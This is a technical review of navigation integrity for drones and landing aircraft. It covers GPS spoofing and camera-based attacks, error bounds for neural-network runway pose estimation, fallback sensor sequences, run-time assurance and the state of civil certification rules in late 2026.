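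Such a failure can occur when VIO takes its starting position from a spoofed GPS receiver, because it then adds correct motion to a wrong position. GPS and VIO agree as long as the GPS offset stays constant. A map matcher can correct the error, unless it uses the spoofed position to choose where to search, as discussed for NGPS.

A shared filter is harder to notice. Suppose software compares each GPS position with a fused estimate that already includes earlier GPS positions. Let the gain be 0.1 and let the GPS error grow by 0.1 metres between updates. Even with perfect odometry, the innovation settles at

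0.1 / 0.1 = 1 metre

After 500 updates, GPS is wrong by 50 metres and the estimate by 49 metres, but they differ by only 1 metre. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* mentions a real case of this, in which spoofing also corrupted an aircraft's inertial reference system, which relies on periodic GPS updates.

Designers can detect false satellite positions by keeping a second position estimate that never uses satellite data and comparing it with the raw GPS position. The second estimate needs its own map fixes to limit drift. It also needs its own clock, because spoofing can corrupt time as well as position. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and an image's timestamp is off by one second, the comparison is off by 20 metres.

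A camera can also stop being an independent check if someone alters what it sees. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) presented early results on this at a USENIX security symposium. When they altered the scene in front of a stationary camera, the positioning software calculated that the camera had moved by up to 252 metres in 30 seconds. In a simulated warehouse flight at a planned height of 3 metres, similar false motion made the drone descend about 70 metres. The simulation evidently let it pass through the floor, which a real drone would have hit.

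The threat to outdoor drones is probably much smaller. The software relied on hand-designed image features, without motion sensors or a stored map, and the real camera was only about a metre from the altered scene. Ebine and colleagues think the attack is unlikely to be practical outdoors. From a height of 100 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 115 metres wide, so an attacker would have to alter a large area.

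Ebine and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and removing moving objects from the images. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) would have helped in their camera test, because it would have recorded no acceleration while the apparent speed averaged more than 8 metres per second. It would be less useful against slow apparent motion, since it cannot detect a constant velocity.

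The detection studies mostly do not address attacks on the sources they use to check satellite positions. Liu and Papadimitratos explicitly assume that spoofing does not affect their network positions or motion sensors. Aldeen and colleagues also assume that no one tampers with the camera, but they conclude that their system would withstand a simultaneous attack on the camera and satellite signals. They base this conclusion on other research into how well vision-language models resist altered images, and did not test it themselves.

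Camera and satellite errors can also coincide without an attack on the camera. Fighting can bring spoofing to an area and destroy the buildings that a map matcher relies on, so both kinds of error may become common in the same place. A failure rate calculated from peacetime test flights would then be too low, even if the two kinds of error were independent on those flights.

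## Bounding the error of a learned runway-landing system

A position that agrees with another source can still be wrong, and the agreement alone does not bound the error. Aircraft that use satellites for a precise approach need such a bound, so their receivers compute one during the flight. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and Airbus, adapts this calculation to a camera and a neural network on an aircraft approaching a runway whose corner coordinates are in a database. The network locates the corners in the camera image, and the software finds the position and orientation (the pose) from which the corners would appear there. The method then bounds the error in each component of the pose. Under its assumptions, the bound holds with a stated probability even if one corner is wrong and the software has not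 detected the error.

### Integrity risk and the alert limit

The alert limit is the largest position error an operation can tolerate. If the error exceeds this limit and the crew gets no timely warning, the position is hazardous misleading information. The probability of this happening is the integrity risk:

integrity risk = P(|x̂ − x| > ℓ and no alarm)

Here x is the true value of one coordinate, x̂ is the estimate and ℓ is the alert limit.

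*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on satellite integrity, gives the requirements for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach down to a height of 200 feet. The alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and the integrity risk must stay below 2 in 10 million per approach. The warning must reach the pilot within six seconds, a limit also given in *ARAIM report 1.0*. For accuracy, the vertical error must be below 4 metres 95% of the time. A few hundred approaches could show that a system meets the accuracy requirement, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether its integrity risk is below 2 in 10 million.

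The aircraft can't measure its own position error, so it computes a bound on it, called the protection level. The probability that the error exceeds this bound without warning must not exceed the permitted value. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew can use the position. Otherwise the system is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments. A bound of 10 kilometres would nearly always hold but would be too large for landing, so a useful method also has to keep the bound small.

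### The residual test

A satellite receiver uses receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to check its measurements against one another. The receiver needs four satellites to find its position. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*, RAIM needs a fifth satellite to work and a sixth to exclude a faulty one.

*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the idea with two readings of the same coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings are 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5. But the difference between two sound readings has a standard deviation of √2, so a difference of 10 is about 7 standard deviations. At least one reading is almost certainly faulty. If both readings were wrong by 10 in the same direction, they would agree and the test would miss the error.

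For any number of measurements, RAIM uses the equation

z = Hx + v + f

The list z holds the measurements, and x holds the unknowns. The matrix H describes the geometry, and each entry is the change in one measurement per unit change in one unknown. The noise is v, and the fault is f, which is zero when every measurement is sound. For a camera, the equation is accurate only for small changes, so z holds the differences between the observed pixel coordinates and those expected at an approximate pose, and x is the correction to that pose. The software divides each measurement by its stated standard deviation, so every entry of v has a standard deviation of 1.

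The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = H†z, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

Because H†H is the identity matrix, the error of the estimate is

x̂ − x = H†(v + f)

The residual is what remains of the measurements after subtracting those that the estimate predicts:

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH†)(v + f)

Any fault is the sum of two parts, f = Ha + b, where b is at right angles to every column of H. Ha is exactly the change in the measurements that a real movement of a would cause, so the software shifts its position estimate by a and no residual remains, because (I − HH†)H = 0. Only b leaves a residual, and it does not shift the estimate.

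The test raises an alarm when the length of r exceeds a threshold τ. Without a fault, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. Designers can therefore choose τ to give the false-alarm rate they want.

### From detecting a fault to bounding its effect

Researchers have applied RAIM to camera measurements for some years, including for drones in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019). *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), by Valentin, Katz and colleagues, is the direct predecessor of the Stanford and Airbus bound and comes from much of the same team. They trained networks on 10,093 runway images to output each corner's position and its standard deviation. On 1,261 validation images, the average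 error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The residual test flagged the error because no pose could fit both the near and the far corners. The team then introduced the same error into all the validation images, and the resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the test catches large errors of this kind. But a smaller error might pass, and the 2025 method does not bound the pose error that would result.

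The new method fills this gap with a bound that has one term for an undetected fault and another for noise:

protection level = gλ + kσ

The factor g is the pose error that a fault causes for each unit of residual it leaves. A fault with a large g can cause a large pose error before its residual is big enough to detect. For each corner, the method finds the error direction with the largest g, then uses the largest value across all corners.

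The factor λ is the largest residual that a fault can contribute while still having the permitted chance of passing the test. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and assign half of it to faults. They assume that each corner is faulty once in 10,000 images, so the chance that one of the four is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. The test may therefore miss a fault with probability

0.000005 / 0.0004 = 1.25%

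Allowing one false alarm in 100,000 puts the threshold τ at 4.8. A fault that contributes a residual of about 7.0 then goes undetected 1.25% of the time, so λ is 7.0. A larger fault goes undetected less often, and a smaller one causes less error.

In the noise term, σ is the standard deviation of the pose component when there is no fault. The other half of the risk budget gives k = 4.6. Adding the two terms is conservative because the worst fault and the worst noise rarely coincide.

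### Four corners and the simulated bounds

Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, so four corners provide 8 measurements. The pose has 6 unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom for checking. If one corner is wrong, the other three provide 6 measurements, exactly enough to determine the pose. If two corners are wrong, the remaining 4 measurements are too few. The four-corner bound therefore covers a fault in only one corner at a time.

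Bruvik and colleagues computed bounds for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with noise of 1 pixel in each coordinate of a 12-megapixel image. The largest bounds were along the direction of approach:

| Distance to runway | Points | Orientation | Along-track bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Known | Below 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
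| 1 km | 20 | Estimated from the image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated from the image | Below 26 m |

Distance is hard to measure when viewing the runway head-on. At 2 kilometres, the near end of the runway is about 184 pixels wide in this camera, and a one-pixel change in that width corresponds to 11 metres of distance. Moving forward also changes the image in nearly the same way as a small change in pitch. The sideways and vertical bounds were much smaller, at 24 to 52 metres. When the orientation was known, they fell to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically at 2 kilometres.

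With four corners and the orientation estimated from the image, the along-track bound is at least ten times the 40-metre horizontal limit for LPV-200. With 30 points at 1 kilometre, the bound is 26 metres, which is within the limit. Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra points, which give the test more to check. After that, the noise term shrinks with the square root of the number of points, and the fault term shrinks somewhat faster. Halving the 26-metre bound would therefore take roughly 120 points, and a runway may not have that many distinct markings.

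The figures at 1 kilometre may be optimistic for a normal landing. The simulated camera was 150 metres up, two to three times as high as on a standard 3-degree descent, and so had a better view of the runway's length.

The figures for known orientation also assume that the orientation is exact. An error of a tenth of a degree would shift every point by about 13 pixels, far more than the 1 pixel of noise in the simulation, and part of that shift would look like aircraft movement. An inertial unit would need to be accurate to about a hundredth of a degree for its error to be as small as the pixel noise. Otherwise, the bound would have to include the orientation error.

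### Faults that move several points together

The bound assumes that faults in different corners are independent. If each corner is faulty once in 10,000 images, two particular corners would then both be faulty once in 100 million. But the 184-metre error in the 2025 study moved both far corners at once, and Valentin and colleagues describe this error as a common failure mode. If a network misjudged the far end once in 10,000 images, this failure alone would occur ten times as often as the whole risk budget allows. The test might catch most of these errors, as it did in 2025, but the four-corner bound does not cover the ones it misses.

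Networks that locate joints in photographs of people also make linked errors. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) found in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that these networks often confuse the left and right legs, which misplaces the knee and the ankle together.

Picking the wrong runway would be a more dangerous error. Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 300 metres apart, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. The marked corners appear exactly where the corners of the right runway would appear to an aircraft 300 metres to one side. The fault has the form Ha, so the position estimate shifts to fit it and the residual contains only noise. The test passes with a sideways error of 300 metres, while the bound stays at a few tens of metres.

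The software can confuse runways of different sizes. If the wrong runway is 20% shorter and 20% narrower than the expected one, the software can still fit its corners perfectly by placing the aircraft 25% farther away and 25% higher. An altimeter could expose that error, but neither an altimeter nor a compass could expose a mix-up between identical parallel runways at the same elevation.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test becomes weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all when the correlation is perfect. Bruvik and colleagues can account for correlated noise if they know the correlation, but this doesn't help if the system unexpectedly chooses the wrong runway.

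Satellite navigation has the same problem. *Advanced RAIM* calls a fault "wide" if it affects several satellites of the same system at once and can make their measurements agree on a wrong position. Russia's GLONASS has had two such faults. Receivers can guard against them by comparing measurements from different systems, because simultaneous wide faults in two systems are rare enough to neglect in aviation.

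A landing system would likewise need a position source that does not share the network's error, such as a radio beacon or a reliable satellite position. Checking for consistency over time would help less. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that look for inconsistencies between successive images, such as objects that suddenly appear. These could detect when the network switches runways during the approach, but probably not when it has identified the wrong runway from the start.

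### The assumed fault rate

Satellite fault rates come from service records and operators' commitments. Approval of LPV-200 in the United States drew on three years of service history. No comparable record exists for neural networks that locate runway corners, and Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring their fault rate to future work.

The bound is sensitive to the fault rate per corner, *p*, because the four-corner method can't monitor double faults. The chance of two or more faulty corners is about 6*p*². When *p* is 1 in 10,000, this chance uses less than 1% of the risk budget. At 1.3 in 1,000, it uses the whole budget and no finite bound exists.

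Using more points reduces the noise but makes double faults more likely. With 30 points there are 435 possible pairs, and if each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, double faults use 44% of the budget. They would be about 20 times the much smaller LPV-200 budget. With that many points, the method can also monitor double faults, but this makes the bound larger. Bruvik and colleagues found that this increase shrinks as the number of points grows.

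Showing with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent corner predictions without a fault, but the 2025 validation set contains about 5,000 corners. The new bounds come entirely from simulated geometry and noise, without any images, and the team plans to test them on runway photographs next. Suitable data are scarce, and according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), vision-based landing studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

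### The network's stated uncertainty

The method also relies on the standard deviations the network gives for its points. A network is calibrated if its errors fall within each stated range as often as they should, such as 95% of the time for the 95% range. Valentin and colleagues found their network close to calibrated on the validation images, but suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20%.

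A 20% error in the standard deviation matters more at very small probabilities. If the true value is 20% larger than stated, the noise term covers 3.8 standard deviations instead of 4.6, and noise exceeds that term about 140 times in a million instead of 5. The fault term leaves some slack in the total bound, but its purpose is to cover faults. False alarms also become about 34 times as frequent. At 30 independent images a second, the average time between them would fall from almost an hour to about a minute and a half.

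The simulated noise may also be too small. The 2025 network worked on crops of 224 by 224 pixels, and the software repeatedly halved the image until the runway fitted. In the simulated view from 1 kilometre, the runway is more than 800 pixels tall, so the software would halve the image at least twice. An error of 1 pixel in the crop would then be at least 4 pixels in the original. The bounds grow in proportion to the noise, so the 26-metre bound would exceed 100 metres. A network that worked at full resolution could avoid much of this loss of precision.

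The four-corner bound also depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Very large errors are so rare under this assumption that reducing the risk budget fiftyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to the LPV-200 figure of 2 in 10 million, raises the bound by only about a fifth.

Real errors may have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the tests by Klushyn and colleagues, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was about 6 percentage points with a normal distribution and 0.2 to 0.6 with a Student-t distribution, which allows more large errors. The tests used photographs of people and counted only correct detections, so they don't show how heavy the tails are for runways. If an error followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same fiftyfold reduction in risk would more than double the noise term.

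Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that calibration errors grow as images become more corrupted, and that stated confidence no longer indicates accuracy under severe changes. Fog at an unfamiliar airport could therefore make the network's errors much larger without a matching increase in its stated standard deviations. The residual test may catch this if the predicted corner positions are inconsistent with one another.

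### Conformal and data-driven bounds

Conformal prediction is a way to get a bound without assuming a normal distribution or listing the possible faults. Developers run the network on *n* calibration images with known answers and give each image an error score. For a new image and a permitted error rate ε, the method keeps every answer whose score would be no higher than the k-th highest calibration score, where

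k = ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋

If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank among their scores, so the true answer falls outside the set with probability at most ε.

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) used this to bound the pose of objects on a table, scoring each image by its worst point. With 200 calibration images, the sets of possible poses contained the true pose in about 90% of images when the allowed error rate was 10%, and in about 60% when it was 40%. The 200 images were also part of the test set, which may have raised these percentages slightly. Most bounds were reasonably tight, but some were so loose that they allowed any rotation.

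Unlike the Stanford and Airbus bound, a conformal bound can cover a network that picks the wrong runway, provided the calibration images contain that mistake as often as real flights do. But it needs far more data to reach the low risk levels aviation requires. The formula gives k = 0, and therefore no finite bound, unless n + 1 is at least 1/ε. A risk of 1 in 100,000 requires about 100,000 calibration images, and a risk of 2 in 10 million requires about 5 million.

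Those images must also be exchangeable with the ones in flight. Yang and Pavone note that this typically fails for a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. The guarantee is also an average, so the bound could hold 99% of the time overall and still usually fail at one airport. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to runway images in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, but they bounded the box around the runway in the image, not the aircraft's position.

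Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, trained a network to estimate the error of a car's position by comparing the camera image with a 3D map. Their software repeats the estimate from 24 nearby positions. If the 24 estimates disagree, the network is unreliable at that place, and the bound on the position error grows.

The target was for the error to exceed the bound in no more than 1% of cases. It did so in up to 5% when the bound used only the network's stated uncertainty, and in about 1% when the bound also used the disagreement between the 24 answers. When Gupta and Gao set stricter targets, either the failure rate did not fall to match, or the bounds and the number of false alarms increased greatly. They describe the number of false alarms as a shortcoming even at the 1% target. The map came from the same drive as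 the test images, so the result provides little evidence about outdated maps.

| Method | What it promises | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bruvik and colleagues | Undetected errors beyond the bound have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, even with one faulty point | Normally distributed noise of the stated size, and independent faults at the assumed rate |
| Yang and Pavone | The true pose is in the computed set for at least a chosen share of images, such as 90% | New images are exchangeable with the calibration images |
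| Gupta and Gao | The error is within the bound with a modelled probability, confirmed at about 99% on one drive | The model of the network's errors holds in new places |

The Stanford and Airbus method reaches much smaller probabilities than the other two because it calculates them from assumptions about noise and faults instead of counting errors in data. Its bound is only as reliable as those assumptions, and the conformal approach could help test them at moderate probabilities.

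### What map matching over open country would need

A map matcher usually has many more than four points. NGPS, for example, requires at least 20 matched pairs, which provide 40 measurements. Solving for a six-component pose would use six of them and leave 34 for checking it. Like the geometric check in NGPS, the residual test would catch scattered wrong pairs but not a match to the wrong field. After such a match, the bound would also be small because there are so many points.

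The method would therefore have to treat a false match as one fault that affects every point, and check the whole fix against a source with independent errors. Odometry is the obvious choice. For one coordinate, suppose odometry predicts the position with a standard deviation of 5 metres and the map fix has a stated standard deviation of 2 metres. An error of *e* metres in the fix moves the combined estimate by 0.86e and leaves a residual of e/5.4, so g is 4.6 metres. If one fix in a hundred is false and the risk budget is still 1 in 100,000, λ is 7.7 and the bound is

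4.6 × 7.7 + 4.6 × 1.9 = 44 metres

A Kalman filter would give a standard deviation of 1.9 metres for the same estimate. If odometry's standard deviation grew to 20 metres during a long stretch without fixes, the filter would give 2.0 metres, while the bound would be about 160 metres. The bound is much larger because it allows for a false fix that passes the test, whereas the filter's figure describes the error only when the fix is sound.

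Without the fix, the bound would be 22 metres in the first case and 88 metres in the second. Accepting the fix makes the position more accurate most of the time but roughly doubles the bound. *Advanced RAIM* notes that least squares is not always the best estimate for integrity, and giving the fix less weight would reduce the bound but make the position less accurate. The software could also withhold the fix when the bound exceeds the alert limit, which the operator would have to set for each part of the route. This would be one way to make the integrity decision that Trukhina and Vashkelis call for in SASGeo.

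A more reliable matcher would help only moderately. If one fix in 10,000 were false, the first bound would fall from 44 to 37 metres. Odometry accuracy matters more. The calculation also assumes that odometry has no faults. If odometry and the matcher each failed independently 1% of the time, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases, which is ten times the risk budget. The drone would then need a third navigation source, and successive map fixes would be a poor choice because they tend to share the same error.

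Even a 1% rate of false fixes may be hard to achieve. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a competition in which nine European teams flew drones without satellite positioning. Some teams matched camera images to satellite images, but this proved highly unreliable at low altitude. The false-fix rate would also change as the ground changed, and nobody can commit to removing the resulting errors within a set time, as satellite operators can with satellite faults.

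The stated accuracy of each fix would also need testing in bad conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks that classify satellite images. Calibrating them on clear images did not help on images with heavy simulated cloud, where the calibration error was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process method roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. Map matching is a different task, but a matcher calibrated on clear summer images could be similarly overconfident over snow or through haze.

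## A proposed sequence of fallback sensors and the rules for certifying it

Bounding the error of a camera fix requires a second source with independent errors, and a drone that has lost its satellite signals has to carry that source on board. In *Navigating Without GPS* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy research centre, Catherine Mignone proposes that the US Department of Defense buy navigation systems that combine several such sources in a set order of fallback. The proposal concerns military drones, which are not bound by civil aviation rules. A civil drone could use the same sequence but would have to meet those rules.

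### The order of fallback

Mignone argues that the individual sensors are mature but that buyers neglect how they work together. Contracts for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for example, specify the autonomy software but not how the aircraft would navigate without GPS or what it would do if navigation failed. Mignone proposes that buyers specify the whole architecture, including each part's known failure modes. Military programme offices would add these requirements by fiscal year 2027, and the department would publish a reference design with open interfaces so that companies could compete to supply individual parts.

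This is a good idea for safety because a system with two excellent sensors can still fail when it switches between them, and a requirement on each sensor alone would not cover the switch.

The sequence has four sources:

| Order | Source | Assumed error | Assumed chance of a fix | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visual matching | About 6 m | Depends on cloud | Cloud, changes of light and season |
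| 2 | Terrain height | 28 m (median) | 78% | Flat ground |
| 3 | Magnetic field | 95 m (median) | 88% | No detailed public map |
| 4 | Inertial sensors | Grows without limit | Needs no fix | Drift |

Terrain matching measures the height of the ground below the aircraft with radar or a laser and searches an elevation model for the same profile. Magnetic matching does the same with small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field. The software uses the visual position as long as its confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise tries the next source in the sequence.

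### The run under full cloud

Mignone built a browser program called loc8 to demonstrate the sequence. The published run covers 25.26 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, with 44 checkpoints and 100% cloud cover taken from live weather data. The visual matcher supplied no fixes. Terrain matching supplied 31 and magnetic matching 10, so the simulated drone got a fix at 93% of checkpoints. At the other three, it had only its inertial sensors. Mignone reports a median error of 21 metres.

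The run is a simulation with assumed accuracies, which Mignone describes as targets for an architecture, not measurements of any hardware. It leaves out sensor noise, GPS spoofing and other deliberate interference.

The assumptions also largely determine the result. With a 78% chance of a terrain fix, and an 88% chance of a magnetic fix if the terrain fix fails, 44 independent attempts would give about 34 terrain fixes, 8 or 9 magnetic fixes and one inertial leg. The published run did slightly worse by chance. It shows that the switching logic works as written, but provides no evidence that a real drone would get a fix at 93% of checkpoints.

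The route makes the terrain figure doubtful. Pratas Atoll is a coral reef around a lagoon, with one small, low island, so a radar altimeter would measure mostly flat water. Mignone names flat terrain as the weakness of this source, yet it supplied fixes at 70% of checkpoints, close to the assumed 78%, so the software evidently made little allowance for the surface. The ten magnetic fixes also depend on a map that is not yet publicly available at the necessary resolution, and Mignone recommends that US and British agencies produce it.

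The reported median error of 21 metres also seems too low. A quarter of the fixes came from the magnetic source, with an assumed median error of 95 metres, and the rest from terrain matching, at 28 metres, so the combined median should be above 28 metres. Mignone gives the 21-metre figure "across reset legs", which may be a different measure from the error of each fix.

The three inertial legs probably matter least. Each is about 570 metres long, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in 29 seconds. In that time, an accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the drone only about 4 metres off. Over ten such legs in a row, the same error would put it more than 400 metres off, so a buyer should ask for the longest run without a fix as well as the share of checkpoints that have a fix.

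### Switching on confidence

Every weakness Mignone lists for visual matching is a condition in which it finds no match or a poor one. The switching rule handles these well. When cloud hides the ground, for example, the matcher reports low confidence and the software switches to terrain height.

The rule does not catch a false fix with a high score, which perceptual aliasing can produce. The score meets the threshold, so the software does not try the other two sources, even if both would have contradicted the fix. The order makes this worse because it puts the source with the smallest stated error first, and that error can be small even when a learned matcher has matched the image to the wrong village.

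The usual alternative is to fuse all the sources at once in a Kalman filter. Fusion alone does not solve the problem either. Suppose the visual fix is 400 metres wrong, the other two sources are right, and the errors in the table are standard deviations. A filter weights each fix by the inverse of its variance, so the visual fix gets the weight

w = (1/6²) / (1/6² + 1/28² + 1/95²) = 0.95

The fused position is 381 metres wrong, compared with 400 metres for the switching rule.

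Even when all the sources are right, fusion barely improves accuracy. The combined standard deviation is 5.9 metres, against 6 metres for the visual fix alone. Switching between sources therefore loses almost no accuracy. It also lets engineers test each state separately and prevents a faulty magnetometer from disturbing the position while the camera is in use.

The coarse sources are much more useful as checks. In combined standard deviations, the visual and terrain fixes disagree by:

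400 / √(6² + 28²) = 14

Any reasonable gate would reject that, and the magnetic fix would agree with the terrain measurement. With a gate of five standard deviations, terrain height can be used to detect visual errors above about 143 metres, and the magnetic field can be used to detect those above about 476 metres. This check would catch a match to the wrong village but not a match to the next row of an orchard.

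A better design would therefore take its position from the best source and run the others continuously to check it. This uses more power and computing, and the terrain check does not work over water. A bad terrain fix will also sometimes make the software distrust a good visual one. But a contract that specifies whole architectures could require such a check and limit the rate of false fixes that each source may pass on. Mignone's proposal does not list false fixes, the most dangerous failure mode, so a supplier could document every listed mode without mentioning them.

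Frequent switching is a smaller problem. When the software switches from a visual fix to a terrain fix, the estimated position can jump by tens of metres although the drone has barely moved, and the autopilot may steer to correct it. Under broken cloud this could happen every few seconds. Designers can make switching less frequent by setting a higher threshold for returning to a source than for leaving it.

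### What autopilots do when satellites drop out

Common drones have a much shorter fallback sequence, which usually ends in a landing. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* (2026) describes the behaviour of three widely used systems. A DJI drone that loses GPS holds its position with downward-facing cameras if it can. On DJI's enterprise models, these work from about half a metre to 30 metres above a textured surface, with at least 15 lux of light. If the cameras cannot do this, the drone switches to a mode that keeps it level but does not let it hover or brake, and it drifts with the wind until the pilot lands it. The switch happens after about 3 to 11 seconds, depending on the model.

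Newer versions of ArduPilot let multicopters continue on dead reckoning before the default landing, but the realistic limit is 10 to 30 seconds, according to ArduPilot documentation cited by DroneXL. PX4 can be set to either make the aircraft descend or terminate the flight.

These responses limit harm by ending the mission, whereas Mignone's sequence is meant to keep the drone flying. The drone therefore relies on the learned matcher during flights that an ordinary autopilot would have ended. Continuing is sometimes safer, for example over a crowd or open sea, but it requires far better evidence that the matcher works than would be needed for a camera that only has to hold a drone still for a landing.

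DJI's enterprise drones also limit height when satellite reception is weak. According to a DroneXL guide, the Mavic 3E and 3T will not climb above about 30 metres in adequate light, or 3 metres in darkness, whatever height the mission plan gives. The guide criticises the limit because it overrides the plan without an obvious warning. The limit makes sense for safety because it keeps the aircraft at a height where its cameras can take over.

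Two common protections, return-to-home and geofencing, depend on the position that has just failed. Return-to-home needs a position to steer by, and DroneXL advises pilots not to press it during a GPS outage. If the position is false instead of missing, return-to-home can run normally and take the drone to the wrong place. A geofence stops a drone from leaving a permitted area, and PX4 lets the operator choose whether to test it against the raw GPS position or the autopilot's combined estimate. Both options expose the fence to spoofing, and the combined estimate also exposes it to the matcher's errors.

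### When the satellite signal returns

A GPS signal that returns after being lost can be more dangerous than no signal, because it may be false and still pass the autopilot's quality checks. If PX4 has no other source of horizontal position, its default mode eventually adopts the returning signal. Mignone's proposed sequence starts after GPS is lost and includes no rule for resuming its use.

A safe rule would drop a satellite position quickly and readmit it slowly. When the satellite signal returned, the software would keep its position out of the filter, compare it with camera fixes over several kilometres, and readmit it only if the two kept agreeing. The delay does little harm while map matching works, since the drone still has a good position.

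After ten minutes on inertial sensors alone, comparing a position with the drone's own estimate is much less useful. That estimate may be more than a kilometre off, so a false position that far away would look plausible. The inertial estimate also gets worse every second the software waits. The software then has to treat both positions as possible until it gets a map fix near one of them.

The slow rule also fails if the camera has locked on to the wrong place, because the software then rejects a genuine satellite signal for as long as it disagrees with the camera. The software should therefore raise an alarm after a set time instead of trusting the camera indefinitely.

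### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is a standard aviation design for putting an unproven component under the control of a proven one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) defines it as an alternative to showing during development that a complex function is safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies it to learned components. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding system is supposed to prevent any effect on safety.

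It works in four steps:

1. The learned component produces its output, such as a position or a steering command.
2. A monitor, which is simple enough for engineers to verify fully, checks whether the output or the aircraft's state is still inside a safe boundary.
3. If it is, a switch passes the output on. If not, the switch selects a backup.
4. The backup, which is also simple and verified, carries out a limited safe action such as holding position or landing.

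The boundary has to leave room for the backup to work. If a drone flies at speed *v*, the monitor and switch need a time *t*, the backup brakes at *a*, and the position may be wrong by up to *PL* (the protection level), the margin from an obstacle or border must be at least

margin = vt + v²/(2a) + PL

At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the first two terms come to 58 metres. Adding the 44-metre error bound from the map-matching example in the previous section raises the margin to 102 metres.

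Like run-time assurance, Mignone's cascade has a main source, a test and a fallback, but its test is the matcher's own confidence. In run-time assurance, the monitor is a separate component with its own evidence. A residual test, a protection level or a comparison with terrain height could serve as that monitor, but the network's confidence score alone could not.

Learned navigation is harder to monitor than learned control. A monitor for steering commands can compare the aircraft's position with a boundary, as long as it has that position. When the learned component supplies the position, the monitor needs another source to check it against. Satellite navigation can serve as both that source and the backup while it works. When it is lost, the learned component becomes the drone's main source of position, and the drone no longer has the check or the backup.

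The remaining simple backup is inertial navigation, which is usable for only seconds. If the limit is 30 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second can cover at most 450 metres on it. The verified part of the system can therefore guarantee a controlled landing nearby, but not a completed route. The operator has to plan a route with somewhere safe to land every few hundred metres, which may be impossible over a city or the Gulf of Finland.

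False alarms also count against a monitor. One that checks the position every second and wrongly rejects one sound position in a thousand would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour on average. If each alarm forced a landing, few long flights would finish. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also lengthen *t* and so widen the margin.

### Civil rules and standards in late 2026

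Four texts are relevant to a civil drone with such a system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aircraft. ASTM F3269 is a practice for run-time assurance. SORA, from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS, is a method for assessing the risk of drone operations. Its European version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

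| Text | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal, with comments closed and no final text | Intended use, operating conditions, representative data, robustness tests, monitoring in service |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December | How developers specified, trained and verified the model |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Current since November 2021 | Safe boundaries, the monitor's coverage, assurance of the monitor, switch and backup |
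| SORA 2.5 (European version) | Adopted, edition of September 2025 | From a declaration to demonstrations checked by the authority, depending on risk |

None of the four appears to set specific requirements for a learned component that becomes the main position source when satellite positioning is lost, though each covers part of the problem.

EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal, which would apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation, was still to come. EASA lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those the work will affect.

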